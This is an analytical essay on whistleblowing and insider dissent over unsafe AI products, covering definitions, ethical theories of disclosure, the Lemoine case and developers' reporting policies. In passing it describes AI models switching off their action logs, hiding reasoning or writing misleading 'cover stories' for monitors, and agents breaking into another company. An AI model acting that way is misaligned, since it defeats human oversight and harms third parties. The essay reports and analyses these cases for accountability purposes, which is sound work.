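# Whistleblowing and Internal Disputes over Unsafe AI Products

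## Whistleblowing and the other ways insiders oppose a product

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. In the AI industry, an insider is anyone who has non-public knowledge of a system through work on it: an employee, a contractor, a data worker who labels training examples, an outside evaluator or a company director. Insiders who think a product is unsafe can oppose it in many ways, only some of which are whistleblowing.

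Suppose a tester works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Her team asked for four weeks to test a new model, but management has moved up the launch, leaving only one. In a few trials the model switched off the logs that record its actions, and she does not yet know why. She can complain to her manager, report to a regulator, resign, sign an open letter with colleagues, anonymously send the test results to a journalist, or refuse to work on the launch. She could also corrupt the model's files so that the launch fails.

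Journalists often call anyone who does one of these things in public a whistleblower. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at its rival Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and posted his reasons on X. A month later he told the New York City Council that the companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes". An AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), called him a whistleblower. The term may fit, depending on whether he disclosed information about the companies' conduct or only gave his opinion of it.

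### What the word covers

Most researchers use a definition from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by two American management scholars, Near and Miceli. The paper defines whistleblowers as current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or bodies "that may be able to effect action".

Near and Miceli's definition of a whistleblower includes people who have left the organisation and people whose actions it controls, so a contractor qualifies, as does a tester who has resigned, but a hacker who steals test results does not. They add that a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice and has to rely on informal power. A head of safety who uses her authority to block a launch is therefore doing her job, not whistleblowing. Outside evaluators are harder to classify because they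 work under an access agreement with the company but answer to another employer. They still have non-public knowledge, so "insider" is a more useful word here than "member". Statutes may define whistleblowers more narrowly. California's law on frontier AI leaves out contractors and outside auditors, according to a critic quoted by Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, on the site OnLabor.

The practice must be illegal, immoral or illegitimate. Near and Miceli take the term "illegitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organisation acts legitimately when its members and society accept its authority to do so. Some firms once required employees to buy the firm's products, and the practice lost its legitimacy when employees stopped accepting it. A rushed test may break no law, so the tester would probably have to argue that it is immoral or illegitimate. Her case is stronger if the company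 has promised a testing period in writing, because observers more readily see wrongdoing when an organisation's conduct conflicts with its stated values. But a few odd trials are ambiguous evidence, which weakens her case. Near and Miceli also acknowledge that management may see nothing wrong because it uses different decision rules or knows more. For example, another team may already have explained the logging failure.

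The phrase "under the control of their employers" in Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing matters more for AI than for the nuclear plant that opens their paper. A company's decision to release or keep using a model that tends to switch off its logs is a practice in this sense, while the tendency itself is a fact about the model. Coxon's warning that developers do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing objectives no one assigned them is mostly a claim about the state of the science. It comes closer to whistleblowing where he describes what companies do despite not knowing how to prevent this. Near and Miceli classify mere suggestions for improving things a member dislikes as another form of dissidence.

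Scholars disagree most about who must receive a disclosure for it to count as whistleblowing. Some count only disclosures outside the organisation, and others count any complaint that goes past the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli did not exclude even reports within the chain of command, because nobody had yet studied whether they work differently, and because telling anyone shows that somebody knows of the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, an online textbook chapter, also gives a narrower definition: a moral protest that releases non-public information "outside the normal channels". Under that definition, the tester's memo to her manager would not count. The wider definition suits AI better, since the people best placed to halt a launch usually work inside the company.

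Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions. The observer judges whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. The sequence can repeat, since an employee whose internal report fails may report again publicly, and one who suffers retaliation may report that as a new wrong. On motives for reporting, they cite a US Merit Systems Protection Board survey of 12,000 randomly chosen federal employees, 65% of whom responded. About 80% of respondents put the chance of achieving something among their two most important motives, and about 40% put protection from retaliation there. These are the stated motives of civil servants around 1980, so they apply only loosely to an AI laboratory. Still, they suggest that the tester will consider whether anyone would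 act on her report at least as often as she considers whether she would face retaliation.

### Exit, voice and damage

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that members of a declining organisation have two basic responses, which he called exit and voice. Exit means leaving, and voice means trying to repair the organisation by complaining or proposing changes. Loyalty, a member's attachment to the organisation, discourages exit and gives voice time to work. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. A tester who resigns is using exit, and she is also using voice if she publishes her reasons.

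Sabotage fits neither category, because the saboteur doesn't try to persuade anyone and instead puts her own decision in place of the company's. Near and Miceli distinguish whistleblowing from unauthorised acts by which employees mean to harm the organisation, such as theft, embezzlement and restriction of output.

| Act | Does it reveal information or impair the system? | Open or hidden? | Who receives it? | Whistleblowing on the 1985 definition? |
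|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint through an internal channel | Reveals | Usually open; some hotlines take anonymous reports | A manager, hotline, safety committee or board | Yes, if it alleges wrongdoing and the recipient can act |
| Report to a regulator | Reveals | Open or confidential | A public authority | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Silent resignation | Neither | Open | The employer | No |
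| Resignation with published reasons | Reveals, if the reasons contain non-public facts | Open | The public | Sometimes |
| Open letter | Often states an opinion; may also reveal | Usually open; some signatories withhold their names | The company and the public | Sometimes |
| Leak | Reveals | Usually hidden | Usually a journalist | Yes, if the material shows wrongdoing |
| Refusal to work | Neither; it withdraws one person's labour | Open | A manager | No |
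| Sabotage | Impairs | Usually hidden | Nobody | No |

Opposition can be secret and still honourable. Near and Miceli accept that whistleblowers can be anonymous and give Deep Throat, the source in the Watergate scandal, as an example. Leaking evidence of skipped tests can therefore count as whistleblowing, but leaking next year's product plans would not. Secrecy matters much more for refusal. If an engineer says she will not work on a launch, her manager can argue, reassign her or reconsider. If she stays on the project and deliberately does poor work without telling him, she is restricting output, and he cannot respond because he does not know she objects.

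Revealing a problem and impairing a product also have different practical effects. By corrupting the files, the tester may delay the launch by a few weeks, but nobody learns that the model switched off its logs. Whether any of these acts is morally justified in a given case is a separate question from what to call it.

### From training to release

A developer first trains the model on a large amount of data. It then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and testers examine these for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Staff then begin to use the model in their own work before customers get it.

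OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and internal infrastructure, and Slack, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A model can thus do harm well before anyone outside the company can buy it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, broke into the software company Hugging Face. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes that attack to unreleased models and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

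Who can stop a model depends on the stage. Engineers can halt a training run, but management decides whether it resumes. Executives decide on release, and the board can overrule them. A court or regulator can intervene only if the law gives it the power and it knows there is a reason to. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a further procedural checkpoint that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. Such a rule would give the tester's findings a formal place in the decision long before launch, though others would still make it.

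### What insiders see before anyone else

The tester knows about the logging failure because she ran the trials. Outsiders will hear of it if the company publishes it or if somebody tells them. Gantt writes that such employees have "unique visibility" into the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists subjects on which the public lacks information, including how developers acquire data, how they handle safety and security, and what they test before release. It recommends whistleblower protections and legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, because both can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. Katyal had already argued in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which concerns an earlier generation of algorithms, that trade secrecy shields proprietary systems from scrutiny and that whistleblowers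 can offset that secrecy.

Outsiders can only estimate how wide the gap is now. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor them. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it may hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. The article is good evidence that the worry is widespread among staff, but weaker evidence about the models themselves, because its sources are unnamed and it contains no test results.

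Outside inspectors are few and tend to arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which does this kind of testing itself, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. After the attack, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. They had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There were so many records that the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

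In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The company promised them checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. That is far more than six days, and it begins during training. The conditions are tight, however:

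- OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the staff with whom Apollo may speak, Mother Jones reports.
- If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR, whose report the station carries, that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack.
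- Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to other staff. Still, a tester who is not on the list and goes to Apollo should expect her employer to find out early in the conversation. The assessors help outsiders learn more about the models, but they do much less to help an employee who wants to speak in confidence.

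### Two borderline cases

Some insiders talk to outside organisations as part of their job. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes his post as saying, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information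 with an outside organisation and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

Whether Korbak was a whistleblower when he talked to METR depends on the definition and on what he passed on. On the narrower definition he was not, because METR was his normal channel. Near and Miceli do not rule him out, since they discuss auditors and ombudsmen whose duties include reporting wrongdoing. One was a Defense Department auditor who said that his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported overcharging by a contractor. If Korbak gave METR records that OpenAI had agreed to share, he was carrying out company policy. If he told METR that the company was concealing or mishandling something, he was blowing the whistle, even if reporting was part of his job. In its statements, OpenAI refers to sensitive information and broken trust but does not identify a message, so the public record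 does not show which he did.

The letter that the three sent on 8 October is easier to classify. They wrote as former members to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, said that communications around the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid, and published the letter on X. This was whistleblowing under the 1985 definition, because they told a body that might act about conduct they believed was illegitimate. That holds even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed them, since the definition depends on what the discloser believes to be wrong.

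If the tester's company puts the launch to its board and one director votes no, she is taking part in governance, even if she loses the vote. She has used a power of her office and told her colleagues nothing they did not know. But suppose management had assured the board that testing was complete, and the director has a copy of the tester's results. If she reads them to the board, she discloses a suspected wrong to people who can stop it. She cannot stop it alone, so she also meets Near and Miceli's condition about authority. Like the auditor, she is a whistleblower whose role calls for such disclosure. If the board approves the launch anyway and she takes the results to the state attorney general, she is also a whistleblower under the narrower definition.

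## When an insider is justified in disclosing

Whether the tester ought to disclose is a separate question from whether she is a whistleblower. Disclosure would break her promise to keep her employer's secrets. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) asks when disclosure is permissible even if it is wrong in some respect, and whether it can ever be a duty, given how harshly employers treat whistleblowers. If disclosure goes beyond duty, the tester deserves praise for speaking but no blame for staying silent.

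### De George's five conditions

The American business ethicist Richard De George gave what became the standard answer. He was thinking of engineers in large corporations and offered his conditions as a "rule of thumb". Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces them. An engineer may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has made her concerns known to her superiors; and
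3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The harm gives an engineer a reason to speak. Reporting internally first gives the company a chance to fix the problem, or to explain why there isn't one, before she accuses it in public. Requiring evidence that publicity will work protects her, since it would be harsh to demand that she give up her career for a disclosure that changes nothing.

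Oddly, De George requires documented evidence only for a duty to disclose. On his wording, an engineer who has been to the board and has nothing on paper may still go public. Later versions often omit this distinction. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) lists evidence among the conditions for permission, and the blog Ethics Sage treats all five conditions as requirements for permission. If the tester who has seen a few odd trials has no copies of the logs, De George's version would still let her speak if the other conditions hold, but the later versions would not.

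De George also states the harm as a fact, not as the engineer's belief. Taken literally, this means a sincere and careful engineer who turns out to be wrong was never justified, and she cannot know beforehand whether she is justified. It makes more sense to ask what she had good reason to believe, as the law does with its reasonable-belief test.

### Applying the conditions to an AI model

De George does not require the company to have broken a law. That suits AI, where a rushed test may be legal. Employees of AI developers complained about this legal gap in their 2024 letter *A Right to Warn*. But De George does require harm that "will be done", and the tester cannot show that, because most likely nothing terrible will happen after the launch. Requiring certainty would rule out warnings about any unlikely disaster, so it is better to count imposing a serious risk as the harm. The engineers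 who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 did not know that its booster rocket seals would fail in the cold. They knew that nobody had shown the seals to be safe at that temperature, and their objection would have been sound even if the shuttle had landed safely.

Exhausting the internal channels takes time, and the tester has only one week. Jeff Morris, who exposed harmful financial advice at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, spent five years pressing the bank and the regulator before he went to the media in 2013, as Novakovic recounts. A teaching page from the Dutch university TU Delft sets a softer condition: she should use as many internal procedures "as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable". Under that condition, she would not have to wait for a board that next meets after the launch, but she would still have to talk to her manager, which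 takes an hour and might reveal that another team has already explained the logging failure.

Evidence is a harder problem, because the document most likely to convince an outsider is often one the insider has no right to take. Even describing its contents can breach a contract. Katyal gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements by revealing that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. A series of US federal inquiries followed. James (1980) had already observed in *Whistleblowing* that a whistleblower may have to break laws or rules on secrecy.

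One solution is to adopt TU Delft's reading of the condition, which counts accessible evidence as well as evidence the insider already holds. The tester could tell a regulator which trials to ask for, when she ran them and who keeps the records, without copying anything. This works only if the recipient can demand the records, which a journalist can't do.

A model's behaviour can also vary between trials, so the tester needs to report how often it failed as well as how. A leaked transcript of three failures would look the same whether they came from ten trials or ten thousand, but the findings would be very different. Rozeboom, in *Whistle-blowing and Conflicts of Interest*, asks for knowledge that is "solid (but not necessarily foolproof)" and for enough of the bigger picture, which here includes the number of trials.

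Disclosure may also fail to prevent the harm or add to it. If a company has already let the public download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, a newspaper article won't get them back. If the tester publishes the exact instructions that led the model to switch off its logs, she also shows attackers how to do it. These are mostly reasons to be careful about what she discloses and to whom. She could give a regulator the instructions and tell the public only that the model failed a test and that management had cut the testing period.

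One objection to disclosure is that it will delay a careful company while a reckless competitor takes its customers. Any company can raise this objection against any disclosure, so it deserves some suspicion. It should count only if a particular rival is close to releasing a similar model and there is evidence that the rival takes less care.

### Davis's alternative: complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks that preventing harm is the wrong basis for justifying whistleblowing. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argues that views like De George's, which he calls the "standard theory", conflict with what we know about whistleblowers. The theory rests on a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice, but whistleblowers usually sacrifice a great deal. Many reveal wrongs that harm nobody in the ordinary sense, or harm that has already happened. They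 also seldom prevent anything, so a duty that depends on likely success would almost never arise.

Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built Challenger's boosters. Boisjoly argued against the launch, his managers overruled him, and seven astronauts died. He then testified to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. His testimony could not save the crew, but it could help keep the commission from producing a false record. A defender of the standard theory could call a false record a harm, but Davis replies that this stretches "harm" until it means little more than "moral wrong".

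He proposes that the duty comes from complicity. Whistleblowers, in words that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes, are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On this account, an insider has a duty to disclose when:

- she learned what she would reveal through her work for a legitimate organisation that she joined voluntarily;
- she believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks; and
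- both beliefs are justified and true.

An insider does not need to show that disclosure will work. Jing (2024) explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on the complicity view, taking part in wrongdoing is wrong whatever its consequences.

If the company tells customers that the tester's team has thoroughly checked the model, her work helps to mislead them. Under Davis's account, she then has a duty to correct the claim, even if the launch will go ahead anyway. Under De George's, she has no such duty, because she lacks strong evidence that speaking would prevent harm. Complicity better explains why someone in her position might feel bound to speak with little hope of success.

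The complicity view does less well with a bystander. An accountant at the same company who finds the test results on a printer has contributed almost nothing to the launch, so complicity gives her little reason to act, even if she could stop a disaster. Her duty would have to come from the ordinary obligation to prevent harm. Some philosophers would reply that silence can make a person complicit, as when someone knows a colleague is harassing students and does not report it. But then nearly everyone who knows of a wrong and stays silent is complicit in it, and the complicity view loses much of what distinguishes it from De George's view.

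Defenders of De George say the paradoxes rest on misreadings, both of the theory and of cases such as Challenger. One possible defence is that his conditions are sufficient for a duty but not necessary, so Boisjoly could have had a duty to testify on other grounds. That reading fits the three conditions for permission better than the two for duty, which De George says "have to be fulfilled". The tester can reasonably draw on both accounts, using complicity as a reason to speak and De George's conditions as a guide to what to do first. She needs evidence under either account, because Davis also requires her beliefs to be justified.

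### Does she owe the company loyalty?

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued around 1980 that whistleblowing combines dissent, accusation and a breach of loyalty. Because whistleblowers accuse their own colleagues, Bok thought they should get their facts right, try other routes first and treat those they accuse fairly.

Ronald Duska denied that insiders who disclose breach any loyalty to their company. According to *Loyalty in business?* (2002), he argued that loyalty is fitting only where a relationship calls on people to make sacrifices and expect nothing in return, and that working for a company is not a relationship of that kind. A company is therefore the wrong kind of thing to be loyal to. In Oxford University Press's summary, the remaining conflict is between what the insider owes society and what she owes herself when she can expect reprisals.

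Duska's first premise is the weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* counts employers among the ordinary objects of loyalty, which it defines roughly as a disposition to stick with an association that one values for its own sake, even when this requires some sacrifice. By that definition many people are loyal to their employers, perhaps especially those who joined an AI developer because they believed in its mission. But being loyal to a company does not show that one owes it loyalty, since the encyclopedia also says that people can be loyal to gangs. Ewin, in *Corporate Loyalty*, likewise holds that loyalty is not always a virtue. So even if Duska's argument fails, anyone who asserts a duty of loyalty still has to explain where it comes from.

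Even if the tester does have a duty of loyalty, it could give way, because an employer can forfeit loyalty through serious failure and greater claims can override it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Larmer also argues that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. Subjects who despised a particular king similarly professed loyalty to the institution of kingship, partly to avoid charges of treason. An employee who reports skipped tests can say that she is serving the company that promised them. Uys and Senekal (2008), in *Morality of principle versus morality of loyalty*, would call her disclosure an act of principle rather than loyalty, because they hold that people can be loyal only to other people or groups of people.

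The political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola go further and treat whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to correct itself, which makes it part of an employee's role. Jing objects that this assumes an organisation that is already transparent and accountable. AI developers only partly meet that condition, since they have reporting procedures but also keep many secrets, and employees cannot safely assume that management will welcome the correction.

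Loyalty seems to add little to what De George already asks of the tester. It is a reason to go to her manager first and to be fair to her colleagues. Her promise of confidentiality is a more definite obligation. Novakovic argues that even a justified breach leaves "moral residue", so that the whistleblower may owe an apology or compensation. Colleagues who did nothing wrong may lose their jobs because of the disclosure.

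### Putting numbers on the decision

Several of these considerations fit into a single inequality. The tester should disclose when

p × r × H > C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, and r is the chance that disclosure prevents harm that a real danger would otherwise have caused. H is the size of that harm. C is the total harm from disclosing, including the insider's own losses, her colleagues' losses and any damage from spreading dangerous information.

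All the numbers below are invented. Suppose the harm would be $100 million and disclosure would cost $2 million. If p is 10% and r is 25%, disclosure averts an expected $2.5 million of harm, so she should disclose. If a colleague then explains some of the odd trials and p falls to 5%, the figure drops to $1.25 million and she should not. The table gives the expected harm averted for other values.

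| Chance that the danger is real (p) | r = 5% | r = 25% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.05m | $0.25m | $0.5m |
| 5% | $0.25m | $1.25m | $2.5m |
| 10% | $0.5m | $2.5m | $5m |
| 30% | $1.5m | $7.5m | $15m |

Disclosure is worth its $2 million cost when it is expected to prevent more than $2 million in harm. If disclosure has only a 5% chance of preventing the harm, a 30% chance that the danger is real is not enough; that chance would have to exceed 40%. A tester who can't find anyone able to act therefore needs to be much surer of the danger than one who can.

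The chance that disclosure works, r, and its cost, C, both depend on the recipient. Suppose that going to a journalist has a 25% chance of working and costs $2 million, as before, while a confidential report to a regulator has a 15% chance and costs $0.5 million. At a p of 10%, both routes are better than silence, but the regulator is the better choice, with a net gain of $1 million against $0.5 million. At a p of 30%, the journalist is better, with a net gain of $5.5 million against $4 million. The two routes are equal when p is 15%. The insider therefore has to compare each way of disclosing with the alternatives as well as with silence.

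The inequality does not separate what the tester may do from what she must do, but dividing the cost between her and others can fix that. Suppose $1.5 million of the cost falls on her, in lost pay and shares, and $0.5 million on other people. Disclosure is permissible if the expected benefit exceeds the cost to others, and a duty only if it exceeds the total cost. With p at 5% and r at 25%, the benefit is $1.25 million, so disclosure is permissible but not required. Disclosing would then go beyond duty, which Davis thinks the standard theory has trouble explaining. Rozeboom also asks whether a whistleblower with children to feed could find other support, and a sum in dollars does not show how much worse the same loss is for her than for a wealthy colleague.

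The inequality leaves out other considerations entirely. A promise has no weight in it unless breaking the promise has bad effects. Complicity is also missing, so the result is the same whether the tester helped to mislead customers or only heard about it.

The tester's own bias is more dangerous, because it changes her estimates without her noticing. A grievance against her manager may raise her estimate of p, while owning company shares that would lose value in a scandal may lower it. Honest error is also a problem when many people hold the same secret. Suppose ten testers see the same trials, the danger is too unlikely to justify disclosure, and each tester has an independent 10% chance of overestimating it badly enough to speak. The chance that at least one of them discloses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone in a group can act alone,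 the person with the most extreme estimate tends to decide for everyone. Before going public, the tester should ask colleagues who have seen the same evidence why they are staying silent. She might learn a great deal about p if they have an explanation for the trials, but nothing if they are silent out of fear.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing in autumn 2021 whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, produced discriminatory or hateful speech. His conversations with it convinced him that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document called *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which contained transcripts. Google looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the US House Judiciary Committee.

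Google put Blake Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching its confidentiality policy. Within days the Washington Post published his claim that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and he put a transcript of his conversations with it online. Google called his claims wholly unfounded, but said it dismissed him in July because he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, including the need to safeguard product information. Most experts who commented agreed with Google that LaMDA was not sentient.

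Nobody has given a good reason to doubt Lemoine's sincerity, and he did much of what De George asks. He told his superiors and took the matter to executives, though apparently not to the board. His case fits De George's harm condition awkwardly, because the victim would have been LaMDA and not a user, an employee or a member of the public. But if LaMDA could suffer, it would be hard to justify excluding it from that condition.

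The main weakness in Lemoine's case was his evidence. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing and conversation can talk fluently about its own feelings whether or not it has any, so the transcripts would have looked much the same either way and should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of p. Lemoine also asked leading questions. Early in the published conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient.

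The threshold calculation would not have stopped Lemoine. Anyone nearly certain of a grave wrong will find that p × r × H exceeds C, so the result is only as good as the estimate of p. Davis's account handles his case better, since it requires the insider's belief to be justified. De George's three conditions for permission handle it worst, because they require no evidence and so come close to permitting what Lemoine did. This is a good reason to follow the later versions and require evidence for permission too, at least when the insider has to break a confidence.

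In Lemoine's favour, expert opinion can be wrong, and a strict standard of evidence will silence some people whose early warnings are correct. The transcripts probably did Google little damage, so C was small for everyone but him, and whether a machine could be sentient is a reasonable question for the public to discuss. A lower standard may be fair when a disclosure does other people so little harm. Still, he could have asked outside specialists what result would count against his view before going public. Lemoine said that his belief about LaMDA rested on his religious convictions. The tester's claim is much easier to check, because someone who doubts it can run the trials again and see whether the logs are sent.

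## Raising a concern inside the company, as an employee or a contractor

Under De George's conditions, the tester should first go to her manager, who may be able to get her more time that same afternoon. If he can't or won't, the next step depends on her employer's reporting rules. Suppose she works at OpenAI, which has published more detailed rules than its rivals.

### How a concern moves through OpenAI

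Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally raise safety concerns in everyday discussions about testing and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. An employee whose concern isn't resolved that way can go to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the caller, and Compliance can send the caller questions through the line without learning their name. But if only four people ran the trials described in a report, anyone who reads it can probably guess who made it.

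Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts. If it concludes that the right people are already making the decision, the matter can end there. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee, or the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises leadership on severe risks. The review is meant to establish whether the right decision makers have enough information, and OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation.

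How much the review can help the tester depends on why the launch is going ahead. If her manager never passed on her results, the review should get them to someone who can delay the launch. If the executives have read the results and want to launch anyway, Compliance can close the matter without anyone else judging whether the executives are right.

The tester might get further by reporting misconduct, which OpenAI defines to include intentional violations of its own policies on safe testing. For misconduct, OpenAI promises an investigator who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30 days. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, counts these two deadlines among the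 policy's main improvements. They don't apply to safety concerns, for which OpenAI promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over. If management knowingly broke a written rule when it cut the testing period, the tester should say so in her report. But an update that took 30 days would still come too late, because the launch is a week away.

The policy gives Compliance no power to delay a launch during its review. OpenAI's leadership can also override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommends removing that power in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can stop a deployment without the agreement of top executives.

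An employee deciding where to send a warning needs to know who holds a veto, but AI companies' published safety frameworks often leave this unclear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They often could not establish who made the final decision or who held a veto. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores cover only the documents, so a company may have a working veto that it does not describe.

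A concern can also get held up before it reaches anyone senior. OpenAI says it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, so the tester should include dates, trial numbers and the rule she thinks management broke. If she disagrees with the outcome, she has no published right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee, as AIWI points out. She is still free to go to a public authority without telling OpenAI first.

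### What the other developers have published

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a dispute over the agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories called on the other leading developers to publish theirs. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

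Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy that December. The published part covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, and leaves other misconduct to policies that were still unpublished. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. The policy is written mainly for employees and directors, though it seems to include research partners as well.

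By July 2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also described an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. It describes only the channel for reporting breaches as anonymous. That channel can cover only the commitments themselves, and the Future of Life Institute reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development. An employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused may now have no breach to report, even if the danger has not changed.

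For companies that publish less, the best information comes from their own answers to a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records answers from four large developers. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer.

| Company | Concerns the policy covers | Anonymous reports | Protection for going outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breaches of law or of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, and pressure to compromise on safety | Yes, with technical safeguards | Broad |
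| Anthropic | The same, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | Yes, with technical safeguards | Broad |
| Google DeepMind | The same as Anthropic | Yes, with technical safeguards | Broad |
| xAI | Breaches of law only | Yes, but no safeguards specified | Reports to a competent regulator only |

The tester would have had a serious problem at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because a rushed test may not break any law. The other three companies would have accepted her concern.

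The answers deserve some caution because nobody audited them. OpenAI chose the broadest option for outside disclosure, in a question that gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples. But its accompanying note mentions only public agencies, and its 2026 policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, so an employee who relied on the answer to speak to a journalist could lose her job.

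Google DeepMind told the institute that it had a public policy, pointing to Google's code of conduct, and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. AIWI does not accept the code as a substitute for those policies, and in January 2026 it still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's description seems fairer, since an engineer can't learn from a general code who will read her report on a model.

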